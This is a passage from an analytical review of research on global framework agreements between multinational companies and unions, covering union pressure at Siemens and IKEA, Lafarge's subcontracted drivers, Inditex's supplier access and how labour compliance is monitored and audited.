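The two Swedish companies also did less well in Colombia and Russia, where they had fewer local unions to work with. Within the United States, the study found no difference between sites in "right-to-work" states, where unions may not require the workers they represent to pay fees, and sites in other states. That is surprising, since these laws weaken unions, but the study covered so few sites that it could easily have missed an effect.

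Fichter and Stevis (2013), in *Global Framework Agreements in a Union-Hostile Environment*, also found that the nine companies they studied applied their agreements in the United States only under union pressure. Most of their evidence was of failures. The security company Securitas signed an agreement with UNI in 2006 confirming that all employees could join unions and bargain collectively. Yet according to Fichter and colleagues, it would bargain only in American cities where the service workers' union already had a contract, and refused petitions signed by hundreds of guards elsewhere. Hadwiger's review, drawing on later work, nevertheless lists Securitas and its competitor G4S among the companies where thousands of guards joined unions, so the pressure may have worked eventually.

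Unions have also used the agreements to defend benefits that the texts barely mention. When American managers of the French cement company Lafarge cut health care for employees and retirees, the local union formed a network with other unions at the company. Two global union federations then raised the dispute with headquarters in Paris under the 2005 agreement. Talks in America resumed, the retirees got their full benefits back, and the company delayed the cuts for new employees until 2012.

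### Siemens and IKEA

The cases of Siemens, a German company, and IKEA, a Swedish one, further test whether home-country unions matter. Both companies faced organising drives in the United States, and Herrnstadt quotes from the letters and the agreements.

Siemens signed its agreement with IndustriALL, IG Metall and its central works council on 25 July 2012. In a letter to an employee dated the day before, the company wrote that a union was not in the interest of workers at an American site where an organising campaign was under way, and that unionised employers could find it hard to compete. A month later IndustriALL's general secretary complained that managers had threatened employees, in violation of the agreement. Siemens replied within five days, denying any violation and saying that by obeying local law it was respecting both the letter and the spirit of the agreement.

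Both sides could cite the agreement. Siemens had promised to cooperate with unions "on the basis of local law", but also to apply the agreement's higher standards wherever national protection fell short of them. The second promise would have had little purpose if obeying American law were always enough, so IndustriALL seems to have had the better argument. However, there was no neutral body to hear it. A complaint that local and national procedures failed to resolve went to the central works council, which could only advise on suitable measures. Herrnstadt knew of no resolution to the dispute when he published his article early in 2013.

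This fits the pattern that Helfen and colleagues found in German companies. But the dispute in India that IndustriALL took to global management suggests that Siemens does not ignore its agreement everywhere.

At IKEA, the Swedish union GS was involved from the start. In 2006 the IAM learned that Swedwood, a subsidiary that made furniture for IKEA, would open a factory in Danville, Virginia. The IAM immediately asked for help from GS, which represented Swedwood's workers in Sweden, and from BWI, which had an agreement with IKEA. All three unions believed that the agreement obliged the company to stay neutral. But the text was written for suppliers and only prohibited them from preventing workers from associating freely. It had no procedure for settling disagreements about what this meant.

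Swedwood hired a law firm known for keeping unions out and campaigned against the IAM. The president of GS visited Danville and found workers afraid to support the union openly. American and Swedish television covered the dispute, and workers in other countries sent several thousand letters of support. In July 2011 the IAM easily won the election, and by December it had a collective agreement.

Herrnstadt thinks the framework agreement helped even though it failed to keep the company neutral. It gave BWI and GS a way to reach IKEA's top managers and meet the company in Danville, and it may have made the later bargaining easier. Soon afterwards, while BWI was in talks with IKEA's global management, nearly 9,000 Swedwood workers in Poland got a collective agreement. Helfen and colleagues see the Danville result as a sign of how much influence Swedish unions have, even at a company that is not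 particularly friendly to unions.

The case only partly supports their argument. The company resisted for years even though it was Swedish and had an engaged Swedish union, which the simplest version of the argument would not predict. The union won after Swedish television, the Los Angeles Times and The Daily Show had all covered the dispute, so publicity alone might explain the win.

### How much local unions explain

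The cases fall roughly into three groups. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, particularly for IKEA, where the workers got a union but the company did not do what the unions thought it had promised.

| Company and place | Change | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish paper company, US | Clear: neutrality and newly organised plants | Swedish and American unions |
| Chiquita, Honduras and Colombia | Clear: recognition and collective agreements | Regional banana unions, consumer campaigns |
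| French service company, Colombia | Clear: first union and collective agreement | UNI, Argentine organisers, local activists |
| Swedish builder, US | Partial: disputes settled, regular talks | Swedish and American unions, BWI |
| German rubber company, US | Partial: existing unions kept, new ones resisted | American and Canadian unions, chemical workers' federation |
| IKEA, Virginia | Partial: union won against company opposition | American and Swedish unions, BWI, news coverage |
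| German builder, US | None found at its own sites | BWI and American unions, with little German help |
| Siemens, US | None by early 2013 | IndustriALL |
| Telefónica and Endesa, Latin America | Little | Spanish unions, with divided local unions at Telefónica |

Strong local unions alone might explain all of this. Wherever conditions clearly changed, local workers were organising, and unions that can run a good campaign can win recognition from companies that have signed no agreement. The Swedish companies' poor results in Colombia and Russia also support this explanation.

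But local strength cannot explain why the two builders behaved so differently in America. They were of similar size, used union labour where unions were strong, dealt with the same federation, and attended the same meeting with American unions in 2006. They differed mainly in how much pressure came from home and how headquarters responded to it. In Colombia, too, the workers at the French company had no union until outsiders helped them build one.

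Barreau, Havard and Bah (2021), in *Effectiveness of an International framework agreement*, studied whether local management kept the promises in four agreements that two French multinationals had signed with global union federations on subjects such as safety and gender equality. From documents, observation and 38 interviews, they similarly concluded that top management's attitude was decisive, both for getting an agreement with real content and for its effect. Local unions also had to mobilise, with the federation's support. This matches most of the cases in the table, although Chiquita and IKEA suggest that enough public pressure can make up for a reluctant management.

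The home-country unions may have caused these changes, with the agreements merely recording their influence. The Swedish paper workers' union had a seat on the company's board and could veto a code of conduct, so it could presumably have taken up the American union's complaints without a framework agreement. The German rubber company is a better test of whether the text itself had an effect, because the pressure from home was weaker there. An employee representative on its European works council said that without the agreement, American managers would not even have discussed changing how they treated organisers. That is a modest effect, reported by someone who wanted the agreement to matter.

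The studies probably overstate how often agreements have any effect, because researchers hear about places where a union tried to use one and seldom interview people at plants with no union. The Swedish paper company had a non-union plant in America, with about 160 workers, that the national agreement did not cover. Its human resources manager said the company would welcome a union there, "but it has to come from the people". The American union thought organising so small a workforce was too daunting, and the plant remained non-union.

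## Effects on suppliers and subcontractors

Headquarters can dismiss a subsidiary's managers but not a supplier's. The supplier has its own owners and has made no promises to the unions. Zito, Cirioni and Stanzani (2017), in *Implementation of International Framework Agreements in multinational companies*, drew on case studies of eleven companies and found it difficult to establish in practice whether suppliers respected the agreements' principles.

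### Why suppliers are hard to reach

Most suppliers have several customers, and a small customer has little influence. For example, a hypothetical garment factory might sell €10 million of clothes a year at a 5 per cent profit margin, and recognising a union might add €100,000 to its annual wage bill. A brand that buys a tenth of the clothes brings in only €50,000 of profit, so the owner would rather lose the brand than recognise the union. If the brand bought 40 per cent, the owner would risk losing €200,000 and would probably give in. Four brands buying a tenth each could have the same influence only if they acted together.

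Experience at Inditex, the Spanish fashion company that owns Zara, fits this. Isidor Boix and Víctor Garrido, who have coordinated its agreement for the global federation, report in *Balance sindical de los 10 años del Acuerdo Marco Global con INDITEX* (2017) that disputes were generally easier to settle when Inditex bought a larger share of a factory's output. They always tried to involve the factory's other customers, with mixed success. Guguen (2014), in *Inditex and IndustriALL Global Union*, quotes an Inditex manager who conceded that even a company of its size has "limited effect if we go it alone".

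Suppliers also subcontract work, and a buyer can't enforce standards in workshops it doesn't know about. Inditex requires suppliers to ask permission before subcontracting, but they don't always do so. In Brazil, one supplier sent work to small workshops in houses in São Paulo, where Bolivian migrants, some of them undocumented, did the sewing. Most of them also lived there.

Labour standards may also weaken further down the supply chain, even when buyers know who their lower-tier suppliers are. *Governing health and safety at lower tiers of the computer industry* compares suppliers' responses to a voluntary industry code and to a European Union directive that restricts hazardous substances. The code had not reached second-tier firms, which supply the buyers' direct suppliers, but those firms followed the directive even without help from public agencies or their customers. The likely reason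 is that manufacturers cannot sell a product containing a banned substance in Europe, whereas poor working conditions do not prevent a product's sale.

Finally, the buyer may have helped to cause the breach. A brand that wants new designs in its shops within weeks and changes its orders at short notice pushes factories towards overtime and short contracts. As a result, according to a Cambodian activist quoted in Gregoratti and Miller's *International Framework Agreements for Workers' Rights?*, factories don't renew the contracts of workers who refuse overtime or take sick leave, and forming a union is even riskier.

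### What a buyer can do, and what it costs

The cheapest measure is the kind of contract clause that Hadwiger recommends, but suppliers can ignore it if they don't expect the buyer to enforce it. Solvay's 2022 agreement at least commits the company to suspending contracts with suppliers that fail to remedy abuses after warnings, according to Global Deal.

Training is also fairly cheap, and suppliers have little reason to object to it. In Turkey in 2013, Inditex and the unions ran parallel seminars for factory managers and workers, then brought the two groups together. Where a factory had no union, its whole workforce elected the worker participants. Training can teach managers what freedom of association means, but it doesn't lower the cost of having a union.

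Larger orders give a supplier a financial reason to comply, but the buyer loses some flexibility because it has to keep ordering from factories with good records when others are cheaper or faster. Before its agreement took effect, Inditex planned to concentrate its orders on the external suppliers that did best in audits. It suspended business with 300 of its almost 1,700 external suppliers in 2006, according to Arasanz Díaz in *Textile multinational signs social responsibility agreement*.

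Dropping a supplier is the harshest sanction, and much of the harm falls on the workers, who may lose their jobs. The buyer has to find and approve another factory and loses its influence over the old one. Workers who expect a complaint to drive away their main customer also have a good reason not to complain. The threat of leaving therefore works best when the buyer does not have to act on it.

### Lafarge's concrete trucks in South Africa

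In *Subcontracting and Labour Standards* (2015), Williams, Davies and Chinguno chose a case in which a framework agreement had a good chance of reaching subcontractors. The French cement company Lafarge was one of three producers that dominated the South African market, and its contractors depended on it. South African law already protected the rights in the agreement, and the country's unions were strong. The researchers tried to trace the agreement through the company to its contractors by conducting 14 interviews, mainly in October 2010, with managers, hauliers, recruitment consultants and union officials.

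The unnamed building-materials company in the study by Fichter and colleagues was very probably Lafarge, whose 2005 agreement has the same "seek to use" clause, so the two studies may describe the same firm. Royal BAM, a Dutch builder that also worked in South Africa, had accepted a firmer duty not to use subcontractors that failed to respect workers' rights.

Lafarge's South African business began outsourcing the delivery of ready-mixed concrete in the early 1980s to save money. At first it used drivers who each owned one truck. Concrete must be delivered before it sets, and the company did not want to depend on individuals, so it encouraged them to expand. By 2010 some contractors ran more than 20 trucks, and about 450 of the contractors' staff worked in ready-mix transport. A plant supervisor said Lafarge did not employ the drivers itself because they would triple the payroll and it would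 have to deal with strikes.

Lafarge still ran the work much as if the drivers were its own. Its national office scheduled the trucks' loads and movements, and its software calculated each truck's profit, load and mileage. When building for the 2010 World Cup ended, Lafarge told contractors in the north to move trucks to the south. The contractors could hardly refuse, because Lafarge owned the mixers on the back of the trucks and had guaranteed the loans the contractors used to buy them, and the contractors could not use the cabs for any other customer. One contractor lost the work for five trucks after paying off the loans on them.

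The company was just as strict about safety. It trained the contractors and made them buy protective equipment from Lafarge so that it met the company's standards. The researchers found no comparable effort on labour standards. A senior human resources manager said the framework agreement had "no impact at all", and a shop steward at the ready-mix business had never heard of it. After pressure from BWI, the parent company had started an audit of its subcontracting, but by the time of the interviews the audit had not made the agreement known in South Africa.

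Williams and colleagues conclude that Lafarge could enforce labour standards with the tools it already used for quality and safety. If they are right, it was unwilling to do so rather than unable. One of its managers claimed otherwise, saying of contractors' working hours and overtime, "we guide them on that but we obviously can't enforce it." But Lafarge scheduled and tracked the trucks, so it probably knew more about the drivers' hours than any labour inspector did. According to a recruitment consultant, it also set the hours, lunch breaks and wage rates of agency staff at its sites, even though the agency was their legal employer.

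Lafarge had reasons for treating safety and organising differently. It loses money when concrete arrives late, and it cannot pass on its liability for safety. But it had outsourced the drivers partly to avoid a larger payroll and strikes, and helping them to organise could bring both back. Its unwillingness to help them was thus part of its business model, and better information about the agreement would probably not have changed it.

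Lafarge's willingness to act would not have been enough on its own, though. An inspector can less easily tell whether a driver feels free to join a union than whether he is wearing a helmet. Even if Lafarge had forbidden its hauliers to punish union members, the drivers would still have needed a union willing to recruit them. The mineworkers' union, which represented Lafarge's own staff, could not recruit them because South Africa's bargaining system assigned drivers to a different sector, and the transport union did not actively try. The drivers paid a fee under the freight sector's collective agreement, but no one represented them at work. That agreement also made freight companies liable for their subcontractors' compliance, but this did not cover Lafarge, which was not a freight company.

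These gaps matter because headquarters in Paris would have to rely on the drivers to report a breach, and drivers who do so need protection. Steve Davies and other colleagues examined this problem in a 2011 article on a construction multinational's subcontracting chains, and found that workers' ability to monitor their own workplaces depended most on how employers controlled labour locally. Williams and colleagues cite that article for what it called a "chicken and egg" problem, in which enforcing an agreement takes a strong local union, but the agreement's main promise is the right to form one.

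The South African case shows that some signatories have much more power over subcontractors than they admit, but not that most do, because the researchers picked a company whose contractors had no other customers to turn to. A fashion brand that buys 5 per cent of a factory's output may lack the power as well as the will.

### Inditex and access to factories

Unions at Inditex tried to get around the chicken-and-egg problem by gaining access to suppliers' factories through the buyer. In October 2007 the company signed an agreement with the global garment workers' federation, the ITGLWF, which later merged into IndustriALL. The agreement covers everyone who makes clothes for Inditex, including workers at every level of subcontracting. After the discovery in São Paulo, a protocol signed in 2012 gave the unions two rights that few other agreements provide. They receive a list of all the workplaces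 in Inditex's supply chain, with details such as the number of workers and production volume, and they may enter any of them.

A joint delegation from Inditex and the unions normally spends a whole day at a factory. It meets the managers and tours the premises. The union members then interview workers they have chosen themselves, with nobody from the factory or Inditex in the room, and compare what they hear with contracts, time records and payslips. In many countries the local union had never been inside the factory before.

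One Moroccan supplier was willing to admit everyone in a visiting delegation except the Moroccan union's representatives. The delegation refused to go in without them and asked Inditex to intervene. Within a week the supplier wrote that there had been a "misunderstanding", and the visit went ahead. The Moroccan union probably could not have gotten that letter by itself.

Boix and Garrido counted more than a hundred such visits in the first ten years. In 2016 the supply chain had 6,959 workplaces with more than 1.8 million workers, so the delegations had reached perhaps 1.5 per cent of the workplaces. The two coordinators do not present the visits as a substitute for Inditex's own audits. They hoped that local unions would copy the method. Since 2021 the plan for applying the agreement has included visits that local unions make without their Spanish colleagues.

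The clearest results are in individual cases. When a supplier fails to pay its workers, the unions ask the brands that bought from it to cover the wages in proportion to their recent purchases. *15th anniversary of the first Global Framework Agreement* (Garrido Sotomayor and Boix Lluch, 2022) names four such cases, in Bangladesh, Turkey, Cambodia and Myanmar. At the Shyms factory in Bangladesh, a structural fault in the building stopped work. The workers received their wages for six months, with support from Inditex, until they could move to safe premises.

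Inditex has also helped reverse dismissals, though often slowly or only in part. In the summer of 2023 the Bangladeshi supplier Dekko Design reached a settlement over 14 workers, after talks with several brands. According to Inditex, the remaining five, all members of the union committee, did not get an agreement until December. Three of them got their jobs back in early 2024, and the other two took compensation. At the Myanmode factory in Myanmar, Inditex announced in 2020 that management would reinstate 75 workers at once and rehire another 545 as business recovered, which left most of them with only a promise of work during the pandemic.

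Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the agreement. The coordinators were evaluating their own work, and Inditex pays the basic costs of the activity. The coordinators say they resolved practically all the conflicts they detected, but they are also convinced that many factories have conflicts that never come to light, so it is impossible to calculate a success rate from their account.

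### River Rich and the problem of orders

The most detailed study of an Inditex supplier is Gregoratti and Miller's account of a labour dispute at River Rich, a Cambodian knitwear factory that also worked for H&M. They drew on interviews, arbitration documents and correspondence with the companies. In October 2006 the workers elected leaders for a new union. Within a month the factory had dismissed 117 people, including 30 union members and leaders. The dismissals were easy because at least 70 per cent of the workforce had short fixed-term contracts. Cambodia's Arbitration Council, a tribunal for labour disputes, sided with the factory in a non-binding award.

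H&M, which did not sign its own framework agreement until 2015, deferred to the Council and stayed out. Inditex agreed to bypass the award and hold talks with the garment workers' federation, the local union and the factory. In February 2007 River Rich promised to take back the 30 trade unionists, but did not. Workers held four strikes in May, and in the last about 1,000 strikers faced 150 riot police. Labour groups in several countries campaigned against Zara and H&M by name.

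A second round of talks in June, which H&M and the factory's Hong Kong owner also attended, had much better results. Twenty-five of the 30 returned with about $1,100 each in back pay, and the other five had found work elsewhere. All 2,500 workers received permanent contracts, which were rare in Cambodian garment factories. The union's membership grew fivefold, to 1,553. When the two sides later disagreed over maternity pay and redundancies, they went to the Arbitration Council, and the union did not strike.

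By the researchers' interviews in 2009, however, Inditex's orders had slumped, and for much of 2010 there were none. The factory had laid off some of its permanent staff and used agency workers at busy times. The union's leaders avoided confrontation because they feared the owner would move production to its other Cambodian plant. Average pay was $72 a month including overtime, the same as in 2007. Inditex had agreed to finance training in industrial relations, but three years after the settlement it had still not taken place.

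The financial crisis had cut orders across the Cambodian industry, so Inditex does not seem to have been punishing the factory. But the union had no say over orders, so the purchasing department could undo what the union had won with the social responsibility department's help. Gregoratti and Miller therefore want global federations to bargain for long-term supply agreements. These would give compliant factories more security, but a factory with guaranteed orders also has less to fear from its buyer, so the guarantee would have to lapse if the factory stopped complying.

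The pandemic exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. Many brands told suppliers they would pay later and cut prices, in some cases by up to 12 per cent, and some factories closed or dismissed workers. Garrido Sotomayor and Boix Lluch write that Inditex guaranteed its own production. Its framework agreement still could not protect its suppliers' workers, who lost wages and severance pay because the factories also depended on other brands that had ordered less.

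Agreements that cover many brands at once could help with this, but a company with a framework agreement may still refuse to join them. In 2025, shareholders questioned Inditex about its refusal to sign an agreement supporting collective bargaining in Cambodia's garment industry. About a dozen brands had committed to it, according to texfash's *Inditex and Next Reject Groundbreaking Deal on Cambodian Worker Wages and Conditions*. Inditex cited its framework agreement and its general support for collective bargaining, an answer IndustriALL called weak and inconsistent.

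### When the buyer leaves

There is much less evidence about what happens to workers after a buyer drops a supplier for breaking the rules. We don't know how many workers at the 300 suppliers suspended in 2006 lost their jobs, or whether conditions got worse. In São Paulo, the workshops that fell below basic standards closed, and the Bolivian migrants who worked in them presumably had to find new jobs. But the migrants quickly obtained legal status, which was probably worth more to them than the work.

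In 2020, after a struggle of three and a half months, the union and management at the Rui-Ning factory in Myanmar reached a settlement with Inditex. It reinstated the union's president with back pay and promised to rehire other dismissed members once the factory was hiring again, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Myanmar union busting win after months of struggle*. The army seized power the following year, and IndustriALL called on brands to leave. By October 2024, Inditex no longer worked with any factory in Myanmar (Inditex, 2024). IndustriALL may well have been right that brands should not stay under a military government, but the workers at Rui-Ning and Myanmode could no longer appeal to the customer that had helped get them reinstated.

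### Whether the changes last

The best candidate for a lasting improvement is Topy Top, a garment factory in Peru that had dismissed 93 trade unionists by 2007. Within hours of an alert from the Peruvian union, a notice about the dismissals was posted in Inditex's own factories in Galicia. Inditex staff flew to Peru the next week, and together with the garment workers' federation and the Peruvian union they got all 93 reinstated. Another 400 workers joined the union within days. Ten years later Boix and Garrido described the union as a basic part of the union movement in Peru's garment industry.

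Inditex settled the disputes at Topy Top and River Rich in June 2007, four months before it signed the framework agreement. The settlements helped bring about the agreement, so they cannot be effects of it. They show that a buyer that already talks to a federation can get results at a supplier when local workers organise and the buyer's reputation is at risk. The agreement may have made such interventions more regular, and its right of access goes well beyond what the unions had before.

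The figures for Bangladesh are discouraging. In 2017, ten years after Inditex signed its agreement, 12 of its 262 supplier factories there had a union, or less than 5 per cent. Bangladeshi unions reported that 850 of the country's more than 6,000 garment factories had one, or up to 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the national figure comes from the unions and because Inditex's suppliers are large, averaging about 1,800 workers, which makes it harder to sign up the 30 per cent that a union needs for recognition. Still, one would expect a decade of special access to have put Inditex's suppliers ahead. Boix and Garrido credit the growth of unions there mainly to the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety.

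None of these studies shows a framework agreement permanently changing a supplier by itself. As in the subsidiaries, substantial gains came only where workers or their unions were already pressing for them, and at River Rich some gains had begun to erode within two years. Agreements remain hardest to implement at suppliers without a union. According to IndustriALL, the Inditex agreement's global union committee noted when reviewing its plan for 2023 and 2024 that implementation at those factories still needed to improve.

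## Who monitors compliance, how often, and what they find

Headquarters can correct a breach only if someone reports it or checks for it. The best evidence on who does this and how often comes from the twelve companies that Haipeter, Helfen and Rosenbohm studied. *Globale Rahmenabkommen am Scheideweg* (Haipeter, Helfen and colleagues, 2023) describes the cases in detail. The chapter in the 2025 volume from the ILO's training centre, ITC ILO, gives a shorter account, and *From words to action* (2026), an article in the journal *Transfer*, draws on the same cases. The researchers gave each company a pseudonym, such as Steel or Pencils, and interviewed people by video because the pandemic ruled out travel.

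### Complaints, schedules and committees

The researchers compared what prompts a check under each agreement. Under event-driven monitoring, nobody looks into a site until someone reports a breach, through a union or an electronic complaints system. Under systematic monitoring, people visit or audit sites on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. The researchers also count continuous work to strengthen local unions as systematic monitoring.

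Some agreements create a joint body, usually a steering committee of managers and union representatives, whose only job is to apply the agreement. Others give the task to an existing body, such as the works council at headquarters or the European Works Council, which represents a company's employees across Europe.

| | Event-driven monitoring | Systematic monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| New joint body | Equipment, Electronics, Paper, Steel | Chemicals, Composite, Pencils, Retail |
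| Existing bodies | Cables, Construction, Machines, Metal | None |

Haipeter and colleagues suspect that no company combines systematic monitoring with existing bodies because regular checks abroad would overwhelm those bodies. At Machines, for example, a company with more than 100,000 employees, the German works council follows up complaints but lacks the capacity to monitor sites around the world. Employee representatives from all regions meet only once every four years, and one of them said that almost no country except China and Japan had ever sent the same person twice.

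A new committee usually has a travel budget and regular meetings with top management. It also deals only with the agreement, whereas a works council has to fit the agreement in among its other business.

### Construction: a one-page agreement

Nobody regularly checks the sites covered by the one-page construction agreement. The global federation BWI, the German union IG BAU and the company's central works council promise to help the company meet the agreed standards. Breaches go to the executive board, which has to investigate and correct them. The parties settle questions of interpretation case by case.

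In practice, a local union abroad complains to BWI, which passes the complaint to IG BAU, and IG BAU decides whether to raise it with management. IG BAU wants solid information first, and it weighs the complaint against its other demands on the company. A German trade unionist told the researchers that the union would not bring up an individual case from abroad in the final phase of a pay round, and conceded this was a weakness. IG BAU is more likely to raise a dispute that has attracted international attention.

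IG BAU's behaviour is understandable, because its members pay it to bargain in Germany. But it means what happens to a foreign worker's complaint depends on the timing of German pay talks. The company called Construction may be the German builder whose American business gave little attention to its agreement. If so, the two studies describe the same weak agreement.

### Steel: a committee that meets every quarter

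At Steel, a steering committee meets in person at least four times a year, and more often in urgent cases. Its employee-side members are the leaders of the German group works council, the chair of the European Works Council, and representatives of the German union and IndustriALL. The head of human resources has to report to it every year on progress and unresolved breaches.

Workers anywhere in the company can file a complaint electronically. This matters most at plants without a union, where they would otherwise have nobody to complain to. If the facts are unclear, management investigates while the employee representatives contact the complainant and the local unions. The committee then compares the two accounts and decides what to do.

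The committee may also visit selected countries once a year, and so far it has mostly gone where someone had reported a conflict. During visits, members check whether the plant has told its workers about the complaints system. One member said the visits had always brought some improvement, such as talks with managers who had previously refused them, but had not always led to a union or a collective agreement. In one eastern European country, the two sides agreed to cooperate better. The researchers recorded no result for a dispute over the company's neutrality.

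Steel's procedure is much better than Construction's because a complaint reaches top management on a known date, and nobody has to choose a convenient moment to raise it. But the committee still depends on workers knowing about the complaints system and being willing to use it. Its employee members, apart from IndustriALL's representatives, are based at or near headquarters, so they are unlikely to hear informally about problems at a plant on another continent.

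Electronics also has an event-driven agreement, but its committee visits plants more often than complaints require. Upcoming visits led local managers in India, China, the United States and South Korea to quickly publish the agreement, which their workers had not heard of until then. This suggests that workers at plants the committee had not visited probably still didn't know about it.

### Pencils: every site every two years

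Pencils is the only company in the study where management and unions jointly audit every site. Representatives of the company, BWI and the German union IG Metall visit with someone from the local union. If the plant has no union, BWI's regional office sends someone instead, which gives BWI a chance to start organising there.

Local management first fills out a standard questionnaire on each point of the agreement. At the plant, the auditors check documents, listen to management's presentation, tour the production areas and talk to employees and local union representatives. The trade unionists lead these conversations, and the head of human resources described them asking workers what their pay was really like. The auditors try to solve problems before they leave.

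Each Pencils site gets an audit every two years, a schedule the company has kept for about two decades except during the pandemic. A trade unionist who knows several companies said that one of Pencils' competitors also audits every two years, but only one site each time, so auditors return to Thailand only every ten years. If a breach is equally likely to start at any time, the next audit is on average one year away at Pencils and five years away at the competitor. A worker whom the competitor sacked for organising would probably have found another job long before the auditors arrived.

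Pencils can do this partly because it has few sites. On a two-year cycle, a company with 20 sites would need ten audits a year, and one with 300 would need 150. If each audit takes two trade unionists three days, including travel, the larger company's audits would take 900 working days a year, or the full-time work of about four people. A large multinational could easily pay for this, but a global union federation with dozens of agreements could not. If the company pays, the unions have to make sure that it doesn't also choose the auditors.

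### What the visits found

Chemicals, a Belgian company, has a steering committee with employee representatives from North America, South America, Europe and Asia. Every year, the committee's members and top managers visit one country, usually for a week, and see several sites if they can. They have been to Britain, India, the United States, Mexico, China, Germany, Bulgaria and Italy. Local managers have to present figures on matters such as subcontractors, temporary workers and meetings with the union. The committee's employee members then talk to local representatives without management present, partly to check whether the presentation was accurate. IndustriALL writes a report, agrees on it with the managers on the committee and sends it to the company's leadership.

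In Mexico, the visitors found that union representatives at two sites lacked basic resources for their work, and the company later improved their equipment. In India, representatives at different sites had no way to coordinate. During the visit, the two sides agreed to set up a national platform where representatives could meet regularly and compare working conditions.

At Pencils, the auditors found that managers in Peru were suppressing attempts to form a union. *Gute Arbeitsstandards weltweit* (Haipeter and Rosenbohm, 2024) reports that the company has since recognised a union there and another in Indonesia. But the most serious breach in Peru came to light without an audit. Management planned to dismiss about 200 people, including ten active union members. The unions' network within the company alerted BWI and IG Metall, and after a public dispute and talks with headquarters, the company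 reinstated unionists and compensated them for lost wages.

The audits helped make this possible, because the network grew out of contacts that union representatives made during them. Its members passed on the news without waiting for the next audit. The audits may therefore be most useful for the relationships they create, which a company would miss if it counted only the problems that auditors recorded.

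The visits seem to have found mostly problems with union representation, and no forced or child labour. This may be partly because these companies treat workers at their own plants fairly well, and partly because local managers know when the visitors are coming. Trade unionists are also likely to notice a missing union office, but may be worse at spotting a chemical hazard. The researchers reported individual episodes without counting findings across all the audits, so we can't tell how much each of these reasons matters.

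### How much the twelve cases prove

Haipeter and colleagues conclude that monitoring works best when it is systematic and a new joint body is in charge of it. That seems right, but the evidence comes mainly from Pencils and Chemicals. Composite, which they put in the same group, has no global framework agreement, though it does have a formal dialogue with unions in South America. At Retail, whose agreement covers only suppliers, the planned joint committee never became active, partly because the people involved lacked the time. Instead, local trainers run workshops at suppliers in nine countries.

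The method also partly produces this conclusion, because the researchers mostly assessed how active the parties were, and an agreement that requires regular audits will lead to more activity than one that doesn't. Results for workers are less clearly linked to regular monitoring. Haipeter and Rosenbohm list improvements in union rights at seven companies. These include Metal and Cables, although their agreements are event-driven and rely on existing bodies. They also include Paper, whose committee normally meets only every two years and makes no regular site visits. After IndustriALL raised a complaint with Paper's headquarters, a plant in Turkey recognised a union and raised wages. Steel is not on the list, although it holds quarterly meetings.

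Paper and Metal did not need systematic monitoring in these cases because workers at the plants were already organising and contacted someone who could help. Scheduled visits probably matter more at plants where nobody would do that.

The researchers also left out agreements that nobody seemed to be applying, and that group may be large. In *劳资关系全球化*, a policy paper published in Chinese, Fichter, Sydow and colleagues (2013) counted 85 agreements in force and judged that most had not been put into practice. The twelve cases show what different kinds of monitoring can do when the parties make some effort, and even Construction is among the more active agreements.

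Haipeter and colleagues think it matters little that most of the companies are German, because the German companies differ so much from one another and one of the two best examples is Belgian. Those differences show that a German headquarters doesn't guarantee good or bad monitoring. But joint audits might work less well at a company whose home-country union is weak, because in Germany IG Metall could supply auditors and had an established relationship with management.

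Evidence from the plants is also thin in places. Although 30 of the 81 interviews were with local trade unionists, the researchers studied no foreign sites at Steel. At Chemicals, they studied Germany, China and the United States but not Mexico or India, so the accounts of those two countries probably come from people who took part in the visits and would like to think the visits were worthwhile.

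### Unions as monitors for headquarters

Headquarters sometimes welcomes union monitoring. *Global Framework Agreements and Trade Unions as Monitoring Agents in Transnational Corporations* describes the agreements at its ten French companies as an alliance between central union officials and central managers, in which the managers hoped to supervise their subsidiaries through the union network. In some of the companies, the two sides coordinated their reporting channels so that headquarters could compare local managers' reports with what the union had heard.

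Monitoring by union members at the plant has advantages over even a good audit. They work there every day, so managers can't easily prepare for them, and they see how managers behave when no visitors are expected. They also cost the company almost nothing extra.

However, it works only if there is a local union with reliable contacts. According to the ITC ILO chapter, management controlled the information channel at the French telecoms company Orange, and Bourguignon and colleagues found that it could hardly vouch for the information without help from local employee representatives. Elsewhere, global federations had no local affiliates or could not afford to support a network. At Endesa, meetings of the international forum did not take place because rival local unions couldn't agree on who should attend.

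It is also unclear how many headquarters want to know about violations. Helfen, Fichter and Sydow (2012), in *Anfänge einer Institutionalisierung grenzüberschreitender Arbeitsbeziehungen*, argue that central managers mainly want to show the outside world that they respect basic labour standards, and that few aim to enforce the standards internally. The French managers may be an exception, or they may have described what they hope to do rather than what they usually do. Managers will welcome a union's complaint if they want early warning of problems, but not if they need a clean record for the annual report.

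### Commercial social audits

Many companies, especially those that buy clothes, toys or food from abroad, pay commercial auditing firms to check labour conditions. The auditor inspects a factory against a code of conduct, looks at wage and time records, and interviews some workers. Pencils' audits include the same steps, but some of the auditors are trade unionists whom the company did not hire and who stay in touch with the local union afterwards.

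Commercial auditors have weaker reasons to find problems, because the brand or the factory pays them and they may lose work if they regularly fail their clients' suppliers. Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. They don't know the auditor, who may be gone the next day, and they may lose their jobs if the factory loses its customer.

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, a leading social standard. The following year the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, published a report on social audits and certification whose subtitle refers to "Twenty Years of Failure to Protect Worker Rights". The AFL-CIO isn't a neutral judge, because it wants unions to do this work, and we can't infer from one disaster how often auditors miss serious hazards. But a blocked fire exit is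 among the easier things to check, and an auditor who misses one is unlikely to notice that workers are afraid to join a union, which payroll records don't show.

Commercial audits can cover far more workplaces than union delegations. The unions' delegations had reached only a small fraction of the workplaces that supply Inditex, and even a mediocre audit of the others may catch an underage worker or unpaid overtime. It makes sense for a company to use both, as Inditex does, as long as it doesn't treat a clean commercial audit as proof that workers are free to organise.

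Company-run checks can also lead people to assume that someone else is monitoring compliance. A human resources manager at Electronics told the researchers that the company had no central process for documenting compliance with its agreement. The manager thought that most of the agreement's rules, such as the bans on forced and child labour, were clearly being followed, and mentioned other audits done outside the human resources department. At Metal, employee representatives only occasionally take part in the company's audits.

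*Industrial relations at centre stage*, by Haipeter, Helfen and colleagues, compares employer-run regulation with state regulation and negotiated agreements on efficiency, equity and voice (the say workers have). Voice is the main difference between a joint audit and a commercial one. In a joint audit, workers' own representatives ask the questions and can pursue the answers later.

### What it means when nobody reports a breach

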